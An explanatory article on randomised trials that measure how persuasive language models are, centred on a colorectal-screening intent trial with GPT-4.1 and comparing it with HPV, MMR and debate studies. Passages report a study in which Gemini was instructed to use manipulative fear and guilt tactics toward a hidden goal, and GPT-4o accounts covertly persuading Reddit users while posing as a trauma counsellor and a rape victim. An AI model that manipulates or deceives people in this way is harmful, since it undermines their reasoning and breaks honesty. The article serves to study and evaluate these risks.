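# Randomised trials as a test of how persuasive language models are, with lessons from health messages

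## What a persuasion trial measures

A persuasion trial is an experiment in which researchers give some people a message meant to change their minds, give other people something else, and compare the two groups' answers. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets what. Public health researchers have long used such trials to test leaflets and reminders, and more recently to test text from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI researchers now use the same design to measure how persuasive the models themselves are. A clinic that runs such a trial wants to know whether a message will help its patients, while an AI developer or a government wants to know how a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour if someone used it to persuade them.

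### Why a before-and-after change is not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a message from a language model makes people more willing to book a dental check-up. (The numbers here are invented.) She asks a panel of adults how likely they are to book one within six months, on a scale from 0 to 100. She keeps those who answer below 60, shows them the message and asks again. Their average rises from 30 to 42, but the message may not have caused all of that 12-point rise.

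Other things could have produced the same rise. The first question may have reminded people about their teeth. Some participants may have guessed what answer the researcher hoped for and given it, which is called a demand effect. The rise could also be regression to the mean. Answers on a 0–100 scale are noisy, so a person who would usually answer 65 will sometimes answer 50. A study that keeps only low scorers therefore includes many people who happened to answer lower than usual, and the group's average tends to rise when the researcher asks again, even if the message persuaded no one. We can't tell from the two figures, 30 and 42, how much of the rise came from the message.

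To measure a message's effect, a researcher needs to know how the same people would have answered without it. Let *Y*(1) be the rating a person would give after reading the message, and *Y*(0) the rating that person would give otherwise. The effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), which nobody can observe because each person either reads the message or does not.

Random assignment gets around the problem for averages. If a coin toss decides who reads the message, the toss is unrelated to people's age, fear of dentists, mood that morning or anything else about them, including things nobody thought to measure. So, apart from chance differences, the average *Y*(0) is the same among readers and non-readers. The researcher can observe this average among the non-readers and use it to estimate what the readers would have said, on average, without the message.

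So she repeats the study with 2,000 people, using a coin flip to assign each person to one of two groups. Half read the message and go from 30 to 42. The other half read a short story about a garden and go from 30 to 37. The message accounts for 5 points of the first group's rise, and the other 7 would have come anyway. Subtracting the second group's rise from the first's removes whatever lifts both groups equally, such as the reminder or the statistical drift.

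The groups can still differ by chance, though these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. If the final ratings have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points, two groups of 100 can easily differ by 5 points by chance, while two groups of 1,000 will rarely differ by 2. Demand effects can also remain, because people who have just read an argument for dental check-ups have a much better idea of what the researcher hopes to hear than people who have read about a garden.

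### The vocabulary of a trial

*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, with 915 American adults who had never been screened for bowel cancer. The trial had four groups, or arms. One arm read a neutral short story and served as the no-message control, which shows what happens without persuasion. Another read patient information written by medical experts and served as an active comparator, which is a rival attempt to persuade. Of the other two arms, one read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the other had a conversation with it as a chatbot.

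The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome between two arms caused by what each was given. Its size depends on which arms are compared, so an effect reported without its comparator means very little. If the dental study had a third arm, in which people read a dentists' leaflet and went from 30 to 40, the model's message would have an effect of 5 points against the story and 2 points against the leaflet. Both figures are correct, but the first shows whether the message does anything, and the second shows whether it does better than what people could already pick up in a waiting room.

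The primary outcome is the measurement that researchers choose in advance to decide a trial's result. They name it in a pre-registration, a public, dated record of the trial's outcomes and analysis that they file before seeing the data. Naming it in advance matters because researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A team that measures 20 outcomes of a message that has no effect can therefore expect one significant result on average. Without a dated record, outsiders can't tell whether the headline outcome is the one the team set out to study.

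Trials use different scales, so researchers often convert an effect into Cohen's d by dividing it by a standard deviation. In the dental study, 5 points divided by a standard deviation of 20 gives a d of 0.25. The result depends on which standard deviation they use. People's first answers predict much of their second ones, and if the researcher removes that predictable part, the remaining standard deviation might be only 12.5 points. The same 5 points then give a d of 0.4. Sehgal and colleagues divided by this smaller kind of standard deviation, which is legitimate, but comparing their d directly with one from a trial that used the full standard deviation is misleading.

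### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Persuasive" can refer to at least four different measurements. Take a message that encourages dental check-ups. Researchers can ask people how persuasive it seems, or measure how far it changes a belief, such as whether check-ups catch decay early. They can also measure how far it changes people's stated intention, which is their own rating of how likely they are to go, or count how many people turn up at the dentist. These measures can give different results, since someone who already goes every six months may rate the message highly without changing at all, and someone else may come to believe it but never book.

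A small study of vaccine messages shows the limits of measuring persuasion by ratings. Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, identified 17 factors in young Chinese women's decisions about vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. These included side effects, convenience and what other people do. For each factor, they compared a human-written message, a GPT-4 message of at most 100 words and a baseline message. Sixty students read the messages in random order and scored each from 1 to 7 on a single statement: "I think this message is persuasive in promoting the HPV vaccination." GPT-4's messages scored significantly higher than the human-written ones on four factors (side effects, stigma, conformity and the example of admired groups) and lower on one, convenience. The other twelve showed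 no significant difference.

This is a little shaky even as a comparison of ratings. If the tests are independent, running seventeen at the 5% threshold has a better than even chance of producing at least one false positive. Dividing the threshold by 17, a common correction, would remove the single human win and leave GPT-4 with three clear wins and one borderline win.

A bigger problem is that Xia and colleagues did not measure whether the students believed the vaccine was safe or intended to get it, before or after reading. Asking about intention at the end would not have helped much either, because every student read both human and GPT-4 messages. No arm saw only GPT-4's text, and shuffling the order of messages does not create one. In the discussion section, the researchers still use the ratings to predict that GPT-4's messages will raise people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19,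 which was not the subject of the study. They concede as a limitation that one question may be too little and recommend looking at changes in behaviour, but the example they give, willingness to vaccinate, is an intention.

Ratings are cheap to collect, and some evidence supports using them. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But that is a correlation across people, and it cannot show which of two messages works better. In another invented example, three readers rate message A at 4, 5 and 6, and their intentions rise by 2, 4 and 6 points. Three other readers rate message B at 3, 4 and 5, and their intentions rise by 4, 6 and 8 points. Across the six readers the correlation is 0.45,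 slightly above the pooled figure. Yet A has the higher average rating (5 against 4) and B has the larger average effect (6 points against 4), so choosing the better-rated message would mean choosing the less effective one.

AI developers have taken the same shortcut. OpenAI once had contractors rate arguments from its model GPT-4o in the style of a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds (Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). The model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o covertly on the forum, where its accounts seem to have reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. The gap suggests that ratings can understate a model's persuasiveness as well as overstate it, but it may have another cause, since the Zurich accounts also posed as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, among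 others.

Persuasion can also affect beliefs and behaviour differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions, using 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The combinations that raised support for a petition most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With only 15 data points, the true correlation could, by a rough calculation, lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. But a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies also found no significant correlation (0.18), so an evaluator who ranks models by how far they shift beliefs has little reason to expect the same ranking for behaviour. The literature review in *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a paper on AI avatars and environmental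 habits, likewise treats effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour as not interchangeable.

### Capability, propensity and manipulation

In most of these trials, researchers tell the model to persuade. Such a trial measures persuasive capability, which is how much a model can change beliefs, intentions or behaviour when it is set up to do so. This differs from propensity, which is how often a model attempts persuasion or manipulation under given instructions. A model could be very persuasive but never try to persuade anyone unasked, or it could try constantly and have no effect.

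*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the best evidence for separating the use of manipulative tactics from their success. It reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model, Gemini 3 Pro, argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one arm it had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another it had the same goal but was told not to deceive. A control arm read information cards. On public policy, the tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on most measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. In the health studies, though,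 the model told to manipulate reversed more people's beliefs, so the link between tactics and success is better described as unreliable than as absent.

Manipulation needs a definition because writers use the terms differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour. Within that, they distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Both accounts draw the line between manipulation and reasoned persuasion in the same place.

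A treatment effect cannot show whether a message manipulated people or persuaded them legitimately. If a model raises intentions by five points on a scale, the measured effect is the same whether it used accurate facts or a frightening lie. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure *persuasive* efficacy because both kinds of influence may contribute to it. To find the manipulation, they had to examine what the model wrote, using a second language model as a judge after checking its verdicts against human ones.

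### Why developers and governments want a number

Some developers have made commitments that depend on measuring these effects. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, includes an exploratory threshold for models able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. Governments also have reasons to measure them. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so applying it can require a judgement about how likely harm is. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state research body, has run studies of how AI changes beliefs and behaviour with more than 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

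Models now persuade people better than professionals do in at least some settings. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat experienced British canvassers by 5.9 percentage points. Linch still thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, and gives more weight to its apparently modest influence in the real world than to results from contrived experiments.

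A developer can rerun a mathematics test on a new model overnight, but a persuasion trial needs new participants each time, and no ethics board will let researchers talk them into something harmful. Health researchers have partly solved these problems. They recruit strangers online, assign them at random, include expert-written material for comparison and name their outcomes in advance. If the persuasion works, the participants are probably better off. It remains an open question whether trials designed to test health messages can also give developers and governments the measure of persuasiveness they want for each new model.

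## A health-message trial from start to finish

Forecasts for 2025 put US deaths from colorectal (bowel) cancer at more than 52,000. Screening tests can detect the disease, and growths that may turn into it, in people without symptoms. The *Clinician Summary* from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommends several tests, including a stool test that people can do at home, usually every year, and a colonoscopy every ten years. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera after the patient has emptied it with laxatives. The Task Force lowered the starting age for screening from 50 to 45 in 2021. Many Americans in the recommended age range are behind on their tests.

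Sehgal and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could persuade such people, and whether that would take a conversation or just one message. Earlier results were mixed. Sehgal's own group had found that a three-minute chatbot conversation about the HPV vaccine did no better than three minutes spent reading a public health factsheet. But in a two-week school-based trial, a chatbot for parents tripled the rate at which their children got the vaccine or an appointment for it.

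### Recruitment, ratings and random assignment

The trial recruited from an online panel whose members answer surveys for pay. A prescreening survey identified US residents aged 45 to 75 who said they had never had a colorectal screening test or were unsure whether they had. Sehgal and colleagues invited 1,299 of them to the main survey, and 984 started it. Of these, 45 left before the final questions and 24 failed an attention check, a question meant to catch people who are not reading. That left 915 for the main analysis, short of the planned 1,096 because the panel was running out of unscreened people.

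The participants were 52 years old on average, 64% were women and 83% were White. About two-thirds had never talked to a doctor about colorectal screening.

At the start of the main survey, participants gave baseline ratings of how likely they were to have a stool test and, separately, a colonoscopy within the next 12 months, from 0 ("extremely unlikely") to 100 ("extremely likely"). The averages were 32.2 for the stool test and 30.9 for the colonoscopy. Both standard deviations were above 30, so the sample ranged from people who had ruled the tests out to people who had nearly decided to have one. Participants also rated how important 13 possible reasons for hesitating were to them, and gave the personal details that GPT-4.1 would later use.

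Software assigned each person to one of the four arms at random, without any contact with a researcher. Sehgal and colleagues describe this step as part of the invitation to the main survey, so it apparently happened before people gave their first ratings. That does no harm as long as people didn't yet know their arm.

Everyone then had to spend at least three minutes with their material, a length that Sehgal and colleagues chose as realistic for public health campaigns. Straight afterwards, participants gave the two likelihood ratings again, and these second ratings were the primary outcomes. Participants also re-rated the reasons for hesitating, scored the material for empathy and effectiveness, and wrote a sentence or two on why it had or had not convinced them.

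### What the four arms received

Participants in the no-message control arm read a short story about a cat and a dog in a storm. Those in the expert arm read a patient page from *The Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) that summarises the Task Force's advice. Both texts were 642 words long, and Sehgal and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a message of the same length. To finish 642 words in three minutes, a participant had to read about 214 words a minute, which is an ordinary pace.

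For the single-message arm, GPT-4.1 wrote a new pamphlet for every participant. The prompt contained the full JAMA text, instructions to be persuasive and to avoid false information, and seven characteristics of the reader: age, gender, education, political ideology, type of community, self-rated health and time since the last visit to a primary care doctor. GPT-4.1 therefore had the same facts as the readers in the expert arm, but it could choose which ones to include, set the tone and tailor the message to the reader.

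In one published example, GPT-4.1 addresses a conservative man of 48 who lives in a suburb, and presents screening as a matter of self-reliance and of protecting "faith, family, freedom". On the JAMA page, the Task Force concludes with moderate certainty that screening people aged 45 to 49 has a moderate net benefit. GPT-4.1 told him that "the benefit of early detection and prevention overwhelms these uncommon risks". Nothing in that sentence is plainly false, but its wording is much more confident than the source's.

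Two clinicians checked the AI's output for accuracy, each reviewing a separate random sample of 50 texts, half from the chatbot and half from the single-message arm. They judged all 100 accurate and clinically appropriate, so the true error rate is probably below about 3%. But only one clinician saw each text, so the check doesn't show whether the two would have agreed. A text can also be judged accurate and still shift the emphasis, as the 48-year-old's pamphlet does.

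Participants in the fourth arm chatted with GPT-4.1. The model had the same seven characteristics and a ten-step guide to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people voice their own reasons for change instead of arguing with them. One technique in the guide is to ask people to rate how important screening is to them from 0 to 10, and then ask why they did not choose a lower number. Someone who answers "four" then has to explain why screening matters to them at all. A 2022 review of 14 randomised trials found that motivational interviewing improves on usual care in colorectal screening, though by varying amounts.

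The conversations did not look much like motivational interviewing. The chatbot wrote 1,226 words on average and the participant 88, although the method is supposed to get the participant talking. Sehgal and colleagues analysed the chatbot's turns with BOLT, a tool that labels counselling techniques automatically. The chatbot drew out concrete details in about 80% of its turns and taught the participant something in 65%, but it brought out the participant's values in only 4% and invited a new perspective in 1%. In a published example, the chatbot answers a question about risk factors with a list of habits such as smoking and heavy drinking. The participant has none of them and replies that they now feel "even more confident" of being at very low risk. The trial tested only one chatbot, which did most of the talking, so its result is weak evidence of what a skilled motivational interview would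 achieve, whether a person or a better-prompted model conducted it.

### What happened to people's intentions

Sehgal and colleagues estimated the effects with baseline adjustment, which means that they compared people in different arms who had started from the same rating. Their fitted equation for the stool test is

final rating = 6.44 + 0.82 × first rating + effect of the arm,

where the effect is zero for the control. Take someone who started at the average of 32.2. The equation predicts a final rating of about 33 after the story, 40 after the JAMA page, 46 after the single AI message and 47 after the chatbot. The control arm hardly moved, unlike the one in the invented dental study. One likely reason is that Sehgal and colleagues selected people by screening history and not by low ratings, so they had no particular reason to expect regression to the mean.

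The table shows each arm's adjusted difference from the control in points, with Cohen's d in brackets.

| Arm | Stool-test intention | Colonoscopy intention |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 13.8 (0.64) | 4.6 (0.27) |
| Single AI message | 12.9 (0.60) | 5.9 (0.34) |
| Expert page | 7.5 (0.35) | 5.3 (0.31) |

All six differences are statistically significant. The chatbot's d of 0.64 comes from dividing by the spread left after baseline adjustment (21.5 points). Dividing by the full spread of the first stool-test ratings (32.8 points) would lower it to 0.42.

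The AI's advantage over the expert page is smaller and holds only for the stool test. On intention to take that test, the chatbot came out 6.2 points above the page and the single message 5.3 points above it. Both differences are significant, but a rough 95% interval for the single message, calculated from the standard errors, runs from about 1 to 9 points, so its real advantage could be slight. On colonoscopy intention, the chatbot came out 0.8 points below the page and the single message 0.5 points above it, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

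An average gain of 13 points could come from a small shift in everyone or a large shift in a few people. To examine this, Sehgal and colleagues counted how many of those who started at 50 or below ended above 50. For the stool test, the odds of crossing were 5.4 times as high with the chatbot as with the control story, 5.3 times as high with the single message and 2.5 times as high with the expert page. Odds ratios of that size can make the effect seem larger than it is. They correspond to about 7% of people crossing in the control arm, 15% in the expert arm and 28% in each AI arm, so most people who started out unlikely to have the test still rated themselves that way afterwards.

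Participants spent an average of 393 seconds in conversation with the chatbot, 180 more than with the single message, but Sehgal and colleagues detected no gain from the extra time. The two AI arms differed by about one point on each outcome, in opposite directions. A later check did not establish that the two formats work equally well, so either could still have a modest advantage.

After a correction for testing many items at once, none of the 13 reasons for hesitating was rated differently from the control in any arm. This is odd if persuasion works by removing objections. People may have become more willing to have a test while caring just as much about the reasons that had put them off. The ratings may also have been too crude to detect a change, since participants judged how important a reason was, and a fear of pain can remain important to someone who has just learned that a stool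 test doesn't hurt.

The trial also shows that participants' ratings of messages can miss differences in the messages' effects. On a 20-point scale of message effectiveness, participants rated the single AI message 0.7 points above the expert page. They rated the chatbot only 0.3 points above the page, which was not a significant difference, even though the chatbot had raised intention to take a stool test by 6.2 points more than the page had.

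### What was planned, and when

Sehgal and colleagues put the trial on record twice. On 19 May 2025 they filed a pre-registration with AsPredicted, a website for this purpose. ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025) explains that researchers answer simple questions about their design and analysis, and the site produces a time-stamped document with its own web address. The document is private at first, and nobody can alter it once the researchers have published it. According to the copy of the official trial record on Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes such records, the first participant enrolled on 11 June, after the plan was filed, and the last finished on 21 June.

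The team submitted the trial's official record to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, on 30 July, 39 days after the last participant finished and 20 days after the first version of the paper became public. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *L. Clinical Trials* that journals should consider a trial only if researchers registered it publicly by the time the first participant consented. Sehgal and colleagues call their registration retrospective.

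The late registry entry is much weaker evidence of what the team intended than the plan from May, though it does not invalidate that plan. For instance, it gives the enrolment as 915, which is the number in the final analysis rather than the number the team had planned for. It also lists Prolific as the recruitment platform, while the paper's methods section lists CloudResearch Connect. The entry includes a rule for excluding people who finished unusually fast, which is missing from the paper's list of exclusions.

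The registry and the paper also define the primary outcomes differently. The registry uses the change in each rating, the second minus the first, while the paper uses the second rating, adjusted for baseline. Both are legitimate, and baseline adjustment is usually more precise. Sehgal and colleagues also analysed the changes as an exploratory check. In that analysis, the single message's lead over the expert page on stool-test intention falls from 5.3 points to 4.2, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero. The chatbot's lead also falls, to 5.1 points, but remains significant. The finding that AI text raises intentions compared with a neutral story holds in both analyses, but the finding that a single AI message beats the expert page is less robust.

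The team says the May plan covered the protocol and the main analysis. They had also decided beforehand to repeat the main analysis adjusting for characteristics such as age, politics and trust in doctors, and this gave similar results. They label several other analyses exploratory, including the count of people who crossed 50, the subgroup comparisons, and the checks on dropout and on whether the two AI formats were equivalent. These results can still be right, but they are more likely than the planned ones to be chance findings.

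The team's conclusions became more careful when they revised the paper. In the first version of *Effect of Static vs. Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), they suggested that short tailored messages may be a more clinically viable route to "health behavior change" than chatbots or expert-written material. In the revised abstract, they say only that such messages may offer a scalable way to raise intentions, and that the effect on completed screening is unknown. The newer wording fits the data better, but it still emphasises tailoring more than the trial justifies. No arm received an untailored AI message, so the trial cannot show how much the seven characteristics contributed to the effect, if at all.

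### Why the stool test and not the colonoscopy?

The AI arms beat the expert page on one test but not the other. In the first version of the paper, Sehgal and colleagues proposed that language models are more persuasive about less familiar, less invasive options, and less persuasive where people already have firm preferences. Colonoscopy is the more common test in the United States, so Americans are more likely to have made up their minds about it. The revised paper keeps a milder form of this idea.

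This guess is reasonable, but the trial hardly tests it. Sehgal and colleagues did not measure how much participants knew about either test or how firmly they preferred one. The closest evidence is an exploratory comparison between people who had discussed screening with a doctor and people who never had, who presumably knew less. The chatbot raised stool-test intention over the control by about 19 points among those who had never discussed screening and by 3 points among the rest. This fits the idea that AI persuades best when the information is new. But the colonoscopy results follow the same pattern, with a gain of about 8 points in the first group and a loss of about 2 in the second. Unfamiliarity may well help explain who responded to the chatbot, but it does much less to explain why the results differed between the two tests.

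The data offer some support for the idea of entrenched preferences. First ratings and trial arm together account for 76% of the variation in final colonoscopy ratings, compared with 62% for the stool test, so views on colonoscopy were harder to shift. But the same pattern would also appear if the messages had made a weaker case for colonoscopy.

The pamphlets seem to have leaned towards the stool test, whereas the JAMA page says that the Task Force does not recommend one test over another. Sehgal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each pamphlet from 0 to 3 on 49 persuasive tactics. Stressing non-invasive choices and stressing the ease of stool tests both averaged about 2. Pointing out that a person needs a test only once or rarely, which is the main selling point of a colonoscopy, averaged 1.4. These scores are not strong evidence, because the model was grading its own output.

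A message that persuades people to take a stool test can also make them less likely to want a colonoscopy, because someone who has a stool test every year doesn't need a routine colonoscopy as well. In one of the published chatbot conversations, the participant asks how long an exam takes, and the chatbot compares a day of preparation and sedation with a few minutes at home. The participant answers that they will probably not get a colonoscopy and would "be more likely to take the FIT test", a common kind of stool test. That is a success for screening as a whole, but it may have counted as a failure on the colonoscopy scale. Colonoscopy intention still rose by about five points over the control in the AI arms, but competition from the stool test could have made the increase smaller.

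Sehgal and colleagues could have measured how much of this was competition by asking participants how likely they were to have *any* screening test. To find out whether the model is really less persuasive about colonoscopy, they would have needed another arm, with AI messages that argued for colonoscopy alone.

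## Choosing what the model is compared with

In the colorectal trial, the effect of GPT-4.1's single message on stool-test intention was more than twice as large when compared with the neutral story as when compared with the expert page. In the mid-2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that no comparison is correct in itself and that each suits a different goal.

The choice of comparison can matter in law too. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines explain what "otherwise" means. It could mean without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with whatever else people might have read.

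Researchers have compared models with no message, neutral text, standard expert material, ordinary people, and paid and practised experts. This list runs roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, though a good expert leaflet may well be more persuasive than an untrained person.

### Nothing, or something neutral

If the control arm gets nothing, the trial measures how a message affects people who would otherwise have received none. A health service that currently sends no reminders may want that figure. But giving people nothing can affect them too. Tappin's example is Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental illness. In a four-week trial, people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list for it. Critics objected that being on a waiting list may itself make people feel worse, which would make the chatbot look more effective than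 it is.

Neutral material is a safer comparison, especially if it resembles the treatment in everything except the argument. The short story in the colorectal trial took as long to read as the written messages, but nobody in the control arm talked to a chatbot. If chatting with an AI puts people in an agreeable mood whatever the subject, the chatbot would appear more persuasive than it is.

*Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports a trial that dealt with this problem well. The participants were 180 American parents who were hesitant about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). In August and September 2025, half of them read four panels of information about the vaccine, with a timer to stop them from rushing, and then had a motivational interview with a language model. The other half had panels and a chat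 in the same format, but about car-seat safety. After baseline adjustment, intention to vaccinate was 1.03 points higher in the vaccine arm on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% interval 0.72 to 1.34).

The experience of reading panels and talking to an AI can't explain that difference. But no group read the vaccine panels without the interview, so we can't tell how much the language model added. Some parents may have changed their minds before the interview began.

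The researchers call the car-seat arm an "active control", which is easy to confuse with an active comparator. The arm contained no argument for vaccination, so in effect it was a no-message control that resembled a treatment arm. To interpret a claim that a model "beat an active control", readers need to know what the control arm received.

### Standard expert material

Public health agencies already have leaflets, so they need to know whether a model improves on them. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says Sharath Chandra Guntuku, a co-author of the colorectal trial, in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026). Guntuku was discussing an HPV vaccine trial in which chatbots did no better than standard written materials.

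*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a separate, much larger HPV trial that compared a persuasive chat with both a neutral chat and a brochure. In October 2025 the researchers recruited 7,368 Americans who either had eligible children who hadn't received the vaccine or had no children yet. All had rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. One arm talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them in favour of vaccination. Another received a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The control arm talked with the same model about an unrelated topic.

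Compared with the unrelated chat, the persuasive conversation raised intentions by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5. The AI's lead over the brochure was about 2 points and was not statistically significant. The 95% intervals implied by the reported significance tests run from roughly −1 to 5 points, so the AI may still have a modest advantage. But anyone who saw only the comparison with the unrelated chat would greatly overestimate the AI's advantage over a brochure.

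The neutral chat was not a perfect control either, because only 5.1% of people dropped out of it after assignment, compared with 11.9% in the persuasive conversation and 14.2% in the brochure arm. The neutral chat looks more like the treatment, but the brochure comparison is less exposed to differential dropout.

The HPV trial makes it harder to attribute the MMR result to the AI, because the CDC brochure alone had 70% to 85% of the effect of the AI conversation. If the four MMR panels worked about as well as that brochure, most of the 1.03 points could have come from the panels.

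Outperforming a leaflet is also weak evidence that a model is dangerously persuasive. In the colorectal trial, some of GPT-4.1's lead over the expert page may have come from its instructions to be persuasive rather than from greater skill. Doctors trying to write the most persuasive accurate page they could might have matched it.

### Ordinary people, with and without a reason to win

Comparing a model with human persuaders shows whether it could do their job, but the result depends on who those people are and how hard they try. Early studies compared models with ordinary people. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments from late 2022, in which 4,829 Americans read policy messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, policy messages by ordinary people, or neutral text. The AI's messages could be as persuasive as the human ones.

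Matching people who have nothing to gain from persuading anyone is not much of an achievement for a model. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid people to persuade in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, including trivia and short-term forecasts. Of these, 180 took it alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

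For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. Human persuaders could earn money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers had a reason to resist bad advice, because the most accurate of them won £10 bonuses. The table shows how often quiz takers answered correctly.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
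|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders looks larger when both are compared with people who took the quiz alone. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people went along with it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders, which makes Claude about 1.3 times as successful at misleading people. But people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so they already got about 30% wrong without being misled. Compared with them, Claude lowered accuracy by 15 points and humans lowered it by 8, so Claude's effect was about twice as large.

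Claude's lead over human persuaders was weaker when it argued for correct answers. It succeeded 3.5 points more often, but the lead fell to 2.7 points and was no longer significant once Liu and colleagues excluded questions that nearly everyone got right unaided.

The length of the quiz also mattered. On the first question, Claude was about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question, while the humans' success rate stayed about the same. A one-question experiment would have made Claude look considerably better. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, which was less persuasive than Claude, in a follow-up that had no human persuaders of its own.

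### Champions, canvassers and cash

A bonus can make people try harder without making them good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four pre-registered experiments that compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people they tried to persuade. Researchers from Oxford, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026.

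In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with instructions to rely on information, a strategy that had worked best in earlier research. People in the control arm chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. (The researchers call this an active control too.)

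The weakest human opponents were 132 randomly recruited laypeople, who earned £12 an hour and could win £10 for a top performance. To find more persuasive people, the researchers ran a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

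The researchers then recruited 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. In a later experiment, the opponents were 19 professional canvassers, people who approach strangers for donations or support. They had typically held around 10,000 such conversations each and were paid £140 an hour.

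| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All four leads are statistically significant. The AI's effect is about 13 points in every row, so its lead nearly doubles from the bottom row to the top only because the humans are less persuasive. The tournament's best performers beat random laypeople by 2.5 points, while debaters with an average of nearly nine years' experience beat those top performers by only 1.1 points.

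The AI seems to have been more persuasive than even the best individual people, not just the average person. The researchers estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, using a method that pulls extreme results towards the average. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had persuaded people. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which is not distinguishable from zero.

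The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 in the debaters' first experiment. The gap narrowed by about a third, although part of that could be chance. The earlier figure of 4.6 uses the AI's average over three experiments, so comparing it with 4.1 makes the change look smaller.

The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write about as little, its difference from the coached debaters shrank to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

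The most likely explanation is the number of claims a persuader can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, which suggests that false claims also help a persuader. But slowing the AI changed its message length, response time and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

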